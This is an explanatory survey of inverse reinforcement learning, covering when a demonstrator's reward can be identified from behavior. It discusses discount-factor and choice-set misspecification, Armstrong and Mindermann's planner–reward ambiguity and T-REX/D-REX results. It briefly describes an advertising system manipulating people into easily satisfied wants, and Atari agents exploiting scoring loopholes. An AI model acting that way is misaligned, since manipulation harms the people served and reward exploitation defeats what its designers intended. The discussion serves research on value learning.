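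These are worst cases, and a sensible learning method wouldn't infer rewards as extreme as −900 and 1,002 in the coffee example. If potentials in this example were limited to between −10 and 10, the same change in the discount factor would shift the value of "around" by at most 0.01 more than under the true reward. Skalse and Abate note that stronger guarantees are possible if the true reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple rewards. But a preference for simplicity can also lead the learner to the wrong reward. A potential of 2 in the middle state gives the detour's two steps rewards of 1.8 and 0, which is arguably simpler than the true reward because only one step has a nonzero reward. A robot with that reward would value starting the detour even if the cup never reached the table.

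### Watching under two sets of conditions

Watching a person under new conditions can distinguish between two rewards that would lead to different behavior under those conditions. Cao and colleagues consider two noisily rational people who share a reward but have different discount factors or face different dynamics. They show that if the two situations differ enough, the two people's combined behavior determines the reward up to an added constant.

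The coffee example shows how this works. At a discount factor of 0.9, the owner goes around 83% of the time, which with β at 2 means that "around" is worth 0.8 more than "over". A second person who wants the same thing but has a discount factor of 0.8 goes around 77% of the time, a difference of 0.6. The robot can write these observations as two equations:

first step + 0.9 × second step − over = 0.8

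first step + 0.8 × second step − over = 0.6

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.1 × second step = 0.2, so the reward for the second step is 2. If the shaped reward had been the true one, the second person would have gone around only 31% of the time, and the same calculation would have given 12. The reward for the first step is 1 less than the reward for "over", but the robot can't determine either reward separately. Adding the same number to the rewards for both opening moves wouldn't change anyone's choices, because nobody in this example returns to the start. Cao and colleagues' condition that the situations differ enough excludes such cases.

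The calculation also shows why two similar situations are of little use. Dividing by 0.1 makes any error in the measured difference ten times larger. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.899, the robot would divide by 0.001, so an error of 0.01 in the measured difference would put the second step off by 10. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the equations have to be stable as well as solvable, because a learner must estimate policies from limited data.

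Observing one person under a deadline can sometimes replace observing a second person. If the arm will switch off after one move, the owner can't collect the reward for the second step of the detour, and goes over the laptop 88% of the time. The learner can infer directly from this that the reward for the first step is 1 lower than the reward for "over". Cao and colleagues prove that watching one person's behavior change as a known deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. This requires that the reward for each action stays the same throughout, that the learner knows the value of the final state, and that the person's possible paths are varied enough.

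### What the reward may depend on

The failures that Skalse and Abate prove concern a learner that has watched only one environment, which is part of why they don't contradict Cao and colleagues' results, though they may seem to. The papers also allow different kinds of reward. In Cao and colleagues' main results, a reward depends on the state and the action, while Skalse and Abate let it depend on the next state as well, such as where a sliding cup stops.

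Two rewards that give each action the same average lead to the same choices in one environment, but they can lead to different choices in another. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery board, where someone who tries to move right lands directly to the right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability one third. One reward might give 3 for landing directly to the right and 0 for each diagonal, while another gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so both produce the same behavior. If the board dries and every move goes straight, moving right gives 3 under the first reward and −3 under the second.

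A learner that assigns a single reward to "move right" has to assume that the reward stays the same when the board dries. That assumption is false if the person cares about where they land. Watching the person on both boards would correct the mistake about straight moves, but two boards give only two averages, which are too few to determine the rewards of three landing squares. In general, the more outcomes an action can have, the more different sets of probabilities the learner needs to observe.

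When rewards can depend on the next state, however, potential shaping preserves behavior under all possible dynamics as long as the discount factor stays the same. Demonstrations from any number of kitchens then couldn't reveal the shaping, but it also couldn't mislead the robot in any of them unless the discount factor changed.

The problem is much easier if the reward depends only on the current state. Two actions in the same state then have the same immediate reward, so if a noisily rational person prefers one of them, it must lead somewhere better. By comparing actions this way, the learner can work out the relative values of all the states that these comparisons link, and from those values the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that a single environment is enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the comparisons link all the states and actions have either predictable results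 or sufficiently varied random ones.

Distance from a laptop fits this description because it depends only on where the cup is, but effort and jerky movement don't, because they depend on what the arm does. The learner can partly check the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. There are usually many more equations than unknown values, so the equations will have no solution if no such reward could explain the behavior.

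### Choosing where to watch

Perfectly rational demonstrators don't reveal how strongly they prefer something, so identifying even a reward that depends only on the state generally requires observing them in several environments. Amin and Singh show that a few are enough if the experimenter can design them freely. They begin by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. One experiment can test all the pairs at once and eliminate half the candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst.

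The experimenter then offers the agent a gamble in each remaining state. The agent can stay in that state forever or take the gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter raises α if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent stays. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's position between worst and best. Each experiment halves the range in which this α can lie for all the states at once, so about 15 experiments suffice for 16 states and a precision of 0.01. The result is exact up to scale and an added constant.

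A real kitchen can't be rearranged in every possible way, so Amin and Singh also study the case where only some environments are available. Their method picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining candidate reward functions. They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With only one maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they tried gave a reward estimate that was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

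*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to noisily rational demonstrators and a limited number of demonstrations. The learner chooses the environment for each new demonstration from a fixed set. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and for each environment the learner calculates how much the best policy would change if the weights changed slightly. Demonstrations in an environment reveal a lot about the weights if changing them would strongly affect the policy there, and nothing if it would have no effect.

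The method first visits each environment to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the largest loss in any available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Adding environments lengthens the first phase but doesn't slow this rate.

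For environments outside the set, the guarantee includes an additional error that no number of demonstrations can remove. It comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behavior in any of the available ones. If the laptop is out of reach in every kitchen where the robot watches, the robot won't learn about laptops, even with careful selection among those kitchens.

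In one experiment, the researchers generated sets of 100 mazes with three goals of different value. A version of the method that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 demonstrations from visiting the mazes in turn. The full method caught up with this version after about 60 demonstrations. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the accessible squares were worth the same.

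Villin and colleagues also tested the methods on 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In some of the training sets, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree. In others, some were nearly redundant and others unusual. The table shows the largest loss compared with the best possible policy, multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

| How the learner used the demonstrations | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
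|---|---|---|
| Chose environments, without a first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Chose environments, with a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Visited environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied behavior from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments were evenly varied, variety mattered more than selection, since using each environment in turn did almost as well as choosing among them. Selection helped more when some environments were redundant. In both cases, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than copying the demonstrator's behavior. Learning a reward had the expected advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments. These were small simulated problems, and the demonstrators followed exactly the model of noisy choice that the learner assumed.

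## What can be recovered when the demonstrator's errors are unknown or modelled wrongly?

The demonstrators in Villin and colleagues' mazes chose exactly as the learner assumed, but real people may not. The laptop's owner may steer badly, forget about the laptop or have a sore shoulder. A robot that doesn't know which has to use the same movements to infer both what the owner wants and how the owner's actions depart from it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't separate the two, however much of it the robot observes.

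### Splitting behavior into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean everything that turns what a person wants into what they do, including skill, habits, biases and false beliefs. Formally, a planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R). A person is modelled as a pair (p, R), and an observer sees only the policy p(R). To give the robot every advantage, the proof assumes that it already knows this policy and the environment perfectly. The robot can predict everything the owner will do, so it has nothing more to learn from watching.

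The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. So if the owner carries the cup around the laptop, the behavior is consistent with wanting coffee on the keyboard but not acting on that preference.

Watching the owner in more kitchens doesn't help here, although it did when the robot knew how the owner chose. A planner can contain separate instructions for every kitchen, so a strange enough planner can fit the owner's behavior in all of them, whatever goal the robot assumes.

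Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that fit any behavior and say nothing useful about what the person wants. For an owner who always goes around the laptop, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward for "around" | Reward for "over" | What a robot serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Go around |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Go over |
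| Indifferent: goes around whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | Anything |

The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. Here it rewards the right action because the owner happens to do the right thing. For the owner with the sore shoulder, who goes over the laptop, it would give the 1 to going over. Under this explanation nobody ever makes a mistake, so a robot that accepts it will copy the person's errors. The anti-greedy pair describes someone who wants the opposite of everything they do and always fails to get it.

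A robot that can't rule out any reward also can't protect itself from high regret by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by adapting a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for robots with corrupted reward signals. Whatever the robot does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have under any reward.

Suppose rewards in the coffee task can lie between −1 and 1. If "around" is worth 1 and "over" is worth −1, a robot that goes over has a regret of 2, the largest possible. A robot that goes around has the same regret if the two rewards are swapped. A robot that flips a coin has an expected reward of 0 in both cases, so its regret is 1, half the maximum. No policy can guarantee a lower regret, because a policy's regret under a reward and its regret under the reversed reward always add up to the gap in expected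 reward between the best and worst policies. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of that gap or more.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

One could object that these explanations are contrived, and that a learner could do what scientists do with contrived theories and prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with the most general measure of simplicity they know, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A learner that prefers simplicity would typically halve an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of program.

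A pair that explains the owner's behavior cannot be much simpler than the policy itself, because adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward produces the policy. A few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. For the indifferent pair, those lines amount to "ignore the reward and run this program". All three pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation of the behavior can be.

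Goals can make behavior easier to describe. "Keep away from the laptop" is much shorter than a list of arm movements for every place the laptop could be, so the shortest program for the owner's policy may well contain something like this goal, along with a routine that plans for it. But the same program also describes the indifferent pair if the whole program is counted as the planner and the reward is set to zero. Relabeling the parts this way doesn't change the program's length.

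If we reverse the true reward and use a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, the behavior also stays the same, and the description grows by only a few symbols. The formula for noisy rationality has this symmetry because it depends only on β multiplied by the reward. A person with a β of 2 for whom "around" is worth 1 and "over" is worth 0 goes around 88% of the time. So does a person with a β of −2 for whom "around" is worth −1 and "over" is still worth 0. Researchers exclude the second person by assuming that β is positive, which no amount of choice data could justify.

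Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the three in the table, because a description of it has to specify how much of each habit is error. For example, people pay more or less for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of someone's wants would have to state how large the effect is for each product. They argue that the policy doesn't contain this information, since judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, between individuals, and within one person from one occasion to the next.

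If that information took 100 bits, a learner that favors simplicity would initially give the indifferent pair odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. Both pairs predict the same behavior, so no observation would change those odds.

This last part is a conjecture supported by examples. The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on it, because even if the true pair were among the simplest, its reversed counterpart would be about as simple, so the robot couldn't use simplicity to distinguish what the owner wants from the exact opposite.

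The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true pair and everything else takes millions of symbols, and choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer. But only a person who already knew the answer could design it. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing both, take little code. This is true of ordinary programming languages, where the greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop and a comparison. Defining "reasonable" in general is a long-standing open problem, so this step rests partly on intuition.

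Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalizing slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward favors a reward of zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner favors the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others could still satisfy the rule.

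### Assumptions that behavior can't supply

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the robot needs normative assumptions, which are claims about which goals are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behavior that nobody can deduce from observation alone. They see their result as a case of David Hume's principle that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is.

Noisy rationality is a strong normative assumption. Shah and colleagues used weaker ones when they learned people's biases from data, and Armstrong and Mindermann call that work a promising first try. For example, if a robot knows the owner wants a plate in the dishwasher and sees the owner put it there, it can rule out the anti-greedy planner for that task. This conclusion carries over to the coffee task only if the owner plans the same way in both.

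Another approach is to look inside the decision-maker. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her action fits two exactly opposite rewards. She holds a full house, which Bob can beat only if he has a pair of tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens.

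If we could read the procedure Alice follows, and saw that it computes odds from the cards and calls whenever they are above one half, we would conclude that she wants money. This works only if we know what the quantities in her procedure stand for, and nobody has labeled them in a human brain. In practice, watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards would probably show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that drawing conclusions from such observations already relies on many normative assumptions.

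Normative assumptions also determine whether a system can recognize its own influence. An advertising system might manipulate people into buying a product and then infer from the sales that they like it. The sales are equally consistent with a rational buyer whose wants depend on the situation and a buyer whose wants stayed the same while the advertisement overrode them. A learner that assigns even a small probability to the first explanation may achieve a higher expected reward by pushing people toward wants that are easy to satisfy.

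### What toddlers do after a failed attempt

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Some of these assumptions may be in place early in life.

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty children aged 18 months, in four groups of ten, with five objects he had built so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. One group saw an adult pull it apart. Another saw the adult try three times and fail, as one hand slipped off the end, without commenting or looking disappointed. Two control groups saw neither the completed act nor the attempts. Each child then had 20 seconds with the object. Children who had seen only failures completed the acts about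 as often as children who had seen the adult succeed, while the control groups seldom did. In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers made the same slipping movements, and children who watched it pulled the dumbbell apart less often than children who watched a person.

Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds interpret people, but not machines, in terms of goals and intentions. Much of the result can be explained without assuming that children infer intentions. A child who sees beads fall just outside a cylinder may notice that beads fit into cylinders and want to try it. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested this explanation with two new conditions. In one, a screen hid the adult's actions, so children saw only how the objects looked before and after. In the other, children saw the relevant parts placed next to each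 other, without an attempt to combine them. Over the full 20-second response period, children in both conditions completed as many acts as children who had watched the failed attempts. Huang and Charman (2005) later found that videos of moving objects had similar effects to videos that emphasized how objects move in failed attempts.

These results don't explain why children responded less to the pincers, but they weaken the case that completing the act requires inferring someone's mental state. Huang and colleagues also describe a replication in which 12-month-olds, unlike 18-month-olds, rarely completed the acts. So whatever ability the children use develops during the second year, through experience, maturation or both.

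Even on Meltzoff's reading, the experiment shows children making only a modest assumption about errors. The adult missed in different directions, as when the stick meant for a button landed to the left of it, then to the right, then too high. Someone who assumes that errors scatter around the goal, which is roughly the assumption of noisy rationality, can work out where the adult was aiming. An adult who missed to the left every time would have been more like the owner with the sore shoulder. The experiment also tests whether children see what an adult is trying to do, which is less than knowing what the adult values. Researchers still dispute whether the task measures children's grasp of intentions or of desires, as *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* reports.

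### How wrong the model can be

In practice, engineers' assumptions about people are never exactly right, so it matters how much error is tolerable. For the standard models, Skalse and Abate work out exactly which differences between the assumed and the true behavior are harmless when the learner has unlimited data.

The answer depends on what the robot needs from the reward. If it needs the correct ranking of all policies, the noisy rationality model can have the wrong β but must otherwise be correct. Suppose the owner's β is 2 and the robot assumes 1. The owner goes around 88% of the time, so the robot infers that "around" is worth 2 more than "over" instead of 1 more. It doubles every other difference as well, so the ranking stays the same. With only a few demonstrations, a wrong β can still do harm by making the robot too confident or not confident enough. The owner's β must also be the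 same everywhere. If the owner takes more care near the laptop than near the shelf, the robot will scale some differences more than others, and the ranking may change.

If the robot only needs to find the best policy, a much weaker condition is enough. The person can choose in any way, as long as they sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. Suppose again that the arm can go around the laptop, over it or over the owner's lap, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. An owner with a sore shoulder goes around 80% of the time, over the lap 15% and over the laptop 5%, because the lap route is the easier of the two bad routes. The robot correctly infers that going around is best, but wrongly infers that the lap route is better than the laptop route. If something blocks the way around, it will carry hot coffee over the owner's lap. The owner who steers badly wants to go around but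 goes over the laptop 75% of the time, which violates even this weaker condition.

A learner that assumes perfect rationality fails under either standard if the demonstrator makes any error. It takes every observed action to be optimal, so after a single slip over the laptop it will conclude that both routes are equally good. Noisy rationality therefore has a clear advantage, even though both models are wrong about people.

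### A slightly wrong discount factor

Most engineers choose the discount factor γ for convenience, and a robot's model of its surroundings is always approximate. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in either, however small, can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards holds. The result covers all the standard models of demonstrators, and probably most new ones, because it follows from potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves behavior unchanged only for one particular discount factor.

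In the delayed version of the coffee task, "around" is worth 1.8 at the owner's discount factor of 0.9, against 1 for "over". A robot that assumes a factor of 0.8 needs a reward that also makes "around" worth 1.8. One candidate gives 9.8 for the first step and −10 for the second, instead of the true 0 and 2:

At the assumed factor of 0.8: 9.8 + 0.8 × (−10) = 1.8

At the true factor of 0.9: 9.8 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0.8

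The robot goes around the laptop as long as it plans with 0.8, because the wrong reward and the wrong factor cancel out. If an engineer later corrects the factor to 0.9, "around" drops to 0.8, below the 1 for "over", and the robot carries the cup over the keyboard.

Errors about physics work similarly. If an action leads to one of three squares with equal probability, rewards of 3,000 for the first square and −1,500 for each of the other two average 0. If the first probability rises from 0.333 to 0.334, the average becomes about 3, which is more than any difference in the coffee task.

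Like the results on changed environments, these are worst cases, and the theorems don't establish how likely a learner is to encounter them. If the robot had assumed a discount factor of 0.899, the same reversal would have required rewards of about 900 and −999.

Skalse and Abate attach a similar caveat to another of their results. They prove that a model can tolerate behavior that is merely close to its predictions only if very different rewards always produce clearly different behavior. No model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward meets this condition. Suppose one owner values "around" 0.001 more than "over", and another values it 0.001 less. With β at 2, they go around 50.05% and 49.95% of the time. They want opposite things, but a tiny disturbance makes one look like the other. However, the problem arises in the proof only for rewards very close to zero, which Skalse and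 Abate consider unlikely. Requiring preferences to have some minimum strength could exclude them. Someone who barely cares which way the cup goes also loses very little if the robot gets it backward.

### The wrong set of options

A robot can model correctly how people choose but be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags infers that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

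In the coffee task, such an error can turn the evidence around completely. Suppose a box blocks the way around the laptop, so the owner can go only over the laptop or over their own lap, and chooses the laptop. The robot compares two hypotheses that start out equally likely. Under the true one, "around", "laptop" and "lap" are worth 1, 0 and −1. Under the reversed one, they are worth −1, 0 and 1. With β at 2, the result depends on the options the robot has in mind:

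| Options the robot assumes | Probability of the true hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Laptop or lap (correct) | 0.88 |
| Around, laptop or lap | 0.50 |
| Around or laptop | 0.12 |

In the last row, the owner's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers, so the robot updates toward the opposite of the truth. When the robot considers all three options, the choice leaves its beliefs about these two hypotheses unchanged.

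Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with four gridworlds that contained lava. A simulated person picked the best demonstration available to them, and a robot inferred the reward twice, once with the correct set of options and once with a wrong one. The researchers then measured how much reward the wrong set cost, so a negative number means that it happened to help. Each row summarizes 24 cases:

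| Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's assumed options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. In the last row, a few very large losses, the worst of them 24.7, raised the average. The losses in the first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must under symmetrical conditions. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, swapping the person's set with the robot's reverses the sign of the loss.

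Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err toward assuming too many options, since this makes the last row less likely. However, they drew most of the option sets at random, and people's blind spots aren't random. In one more realistic test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long path through lava. The robot's loss was 0.666, although the option set it assumed was only slightly wrong.

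A robot can at least detect one kind of error. If the person does something outside the assumed set of behaviors, the robot can infer that the set is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

### Do the worst cases happen?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study whether small errors in the model of the demonstrator lead to small errors in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. If the model predicts that the owner goes around the laptop 83% of the time and the true figure is 88%, the divergence is about 0.01. For the owner who goes over the laptop 75% of the time when the model predicts 12%, it is about 1.06.

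Their first result supports the pessimistic view. When actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, one can construct a person whose behavior stays within that tolerance of the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is bizarre because the person must follow the model everywhere except in tiny regions around exactly the actions the robot observed, and must greatly overvalue those actions.

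The second result excludes such people. It assumes, roughly, that raising the reward for something never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't make them choose vanilla. The technical condition is strong log-concavity, with a constant c that measures how sharply the likelihood of an action falls as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Then, on average over sets of demonstrations:

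squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the model and the person

A better model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence has a limit proportional to the error in the discount factor or in the person's beliefs about the dynamics. These limits can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500.

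This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, because the learner considers different rewards in each case. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one candidate fits the data best, which rules out potential shaping. A robot estimating only how much the owner dislikes having coffee near the laptop never considers rewards like 900 and −999. Skalse and Abate object that real problems seldom have a unique best-fitting reward, that Hong and colleagues leave the log-concavity condition mostly unexamined, and that rewards with similar numbers can still lead to very different behavior. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem on a three-by-three grid that violates the condition. In it, moving up is best when the unknown reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

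In all their experiments, however, small errors in the model of the demonstrator came with small errors in the inferred reward. In three small gridworlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, simulated pilots misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly.

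Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position from this behavior. Its errors were largest when it assumed the pilots were near-optimal. As the researchers blended more of the real human behavior into its model, its estimate improved steadily, with no sudden failures.

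This is evidence that people's natural errors mislead a learner less than the errors mathematicians can construct. It comes from ten people playing one game, where a cloned policy stood in for the players and the reward was a single number. The researchers also improved the learner's model by mixing in human behavior for landing pads whose positions were already known, whereas a robot in the owner's kitchen would have to improve its model without knowing what the owner wants.

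## Can a system learn better behavior than any of its demonstrators showed?

The methods described so far correct one person's errors with a better model of that person. When several people demonstrate the same task, a robot can also compare their demonstrations and might be able to combine what each person does well.

Suppose Ana and Ben both teach the robot to bring coffee. The cup should go around the laptop and end up on a coaster, and each of these is worth 1 point. Ana always goes around the laptop but puts the cup down on bare wood. Ben carries the cup over the laptop but always uses a coaster. Every trip they show the robot therefore earns 1 point out of a possible 2.

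### Why copying and averaging keep the flaws

In the combined demonstrations, half the trips go around the laptop and half end on a coaster. A cloned policy that reacts only to the current situation does each of these half the time. A quarter of its trips get both steps right, but another quarter get both wrong, which neither Ana nor Ben ever did. On average it earns 1, the same as they do.

Maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method built on noisy rationality, does no better. It looks for a reward whose noisily rational policy has the same average features as the demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove that if all demonstrators give the same number of demonstrations, this policy's average true reward exactly equals the demonstrators'. In the example, the demonstrations include as many trips over the laptop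 as around it, so the learned reward gives the laptop no weight.

If Ana and Ben made only occasional, random mistakes, a robot could get both steps right by choosing the more common option each time. But it needs information beyond the demonstrations to outperform people whose mistakes are habits.

### Learning from a ranking

One kind of extra information is an ordering of the demonstrations from worst to best. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that looks for a reward that explains the ordering, whereas ordinary IRL looks for one that makes all the demonstrations look good. A neural network predicts a reward for every moment of a demonstration, and these predictions add up to a total R. For each pair in which demonstration j ranks above demonstration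 i, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log [exp(R_j) ÷ (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))]

The fraction is the noisy rationality formula for a choice between two options, with β set to 1. The loss is 0.13 if the better demonstration's total is 2 higher, 0.69 if the totals are equal, and 2.13 if the better demonstration's total is 2 lower. A reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any unranked behavior by a perfectly rational person, but it fits a ranking poorly.

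The learned reward can also apply to behavior that nobody demonstrated. In the video game Space Invaders, better demonstrations destroy more aliens. The network predicted its highest reward for a screen with no aliens left, which no demonstration had reached. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can then search for a way to reach such a screen.

T-REX still needs someone to rank the demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) automates this step with a method called D-REX. It trains a clone of the demonstrator, then replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones, from 2% to 100% in the Atari video games. D-REX assumes that more random actions mean worse play, so it ranks games with fewer of them higher and passes the ranking to T-REX.

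In both sets of Atari experiments, the demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing programs. T-REX received 12 per game, ranked by true score, and D-REX received 10 without a ranking:

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
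| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. This was a large advance in 2019, since a leading imitation method scored nothing or almost nothing on most of the games in the T-REX tests. The scores somewhat overstate performance because they come from the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the true score.

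The biggest gains were in Q*bert, but they are weak evidence that the methods learned what the demonstrator wanted. The T-REX reward tracked the true score poorly in this game, but the policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Someone who demonstrated ordinary play might not have wanted either strategy.

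Results with people were mixed. Using novices' games ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human game in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, where players must navigate mazes and balance several goals. In another test, paid online workers compared the programs' games, and their majority judgments were right 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the judgments were least accurate.

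D-REX assumes that noise makes behavior worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex tasks. Results in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) show that it can fail even in a simple one. A program that had to pick up a key and unlock a door earned 0.87 on average when it followed its policy exactly, and 0.90 when a tenth of its actions were random. The random actions helped by freeing the program when its policy got stuck.

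A more serious problem is that D-REX treats a habit as good behavior. The owner with the sore shoulder always carries the cup over the laptop, so the clone does too, and the cup goes around the laptop only when random actions take it there. D-REX would rank those trips lower and learn to avoid them. T-REX could learn to go around, but only if someone ranked the trips correctly.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove a condition that guarantees a better policy than the demonstrations:

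demonstrators' shortfall > feature mismatch + 2 × largest reward error ÷ (1 − γ)

The shortfall is how far the demonstrations fall below the best possible behavior on average. The feature mismatch is the largest difference between the learned policy and the best policy in any one feature. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward error of at most 0.05 in any state, the reward-error term is 1, so the shortfall must exceed 1 plus the feature mismatch.

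Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to surpass, provided that the learned reward is accurate. This condition is demanding because it depends on the reward's largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration reached but a better policy may well reach. Meeting the condition is sufficient but not necessary for extrapolation to succeed.

### Estimating who is good at what

ILEED, the method that Beliaev and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't need a ranking. It only needs to know which person gave which demonstration. It assumes that there is one best policy, and that each person follows this policy with a probability equal to their skill and otherwise acts at random:

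P(action) = skill × P(action under the best policy) + (1 − skill) ÷ number of actions

A person's skill lies between 0 and 1 and can vary by situation. ILEED describes each situation by the abilities it requires and each person by how much of each ability they have, then combines the two into a skill level. It estimates the best policy, the people's abilities and the descriptions of situations together, choosing the values that make the observed actions as likely as possible.

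Suppose Ana goes around the laptop on both of her trips, while Ben, who is guessing, goes around once and over once. A single policy cloned from all four trips would go around 75% of the time, which gives those trips a probability of 0.75³ × 0.25 = 0.105. If the best policy always goes around, and Ana's skill here is 1 and Ben's is 0, the same trips have a probability of 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. ILEED selects the second explanation because it makes the trips more probable, and so learns to go around every time.

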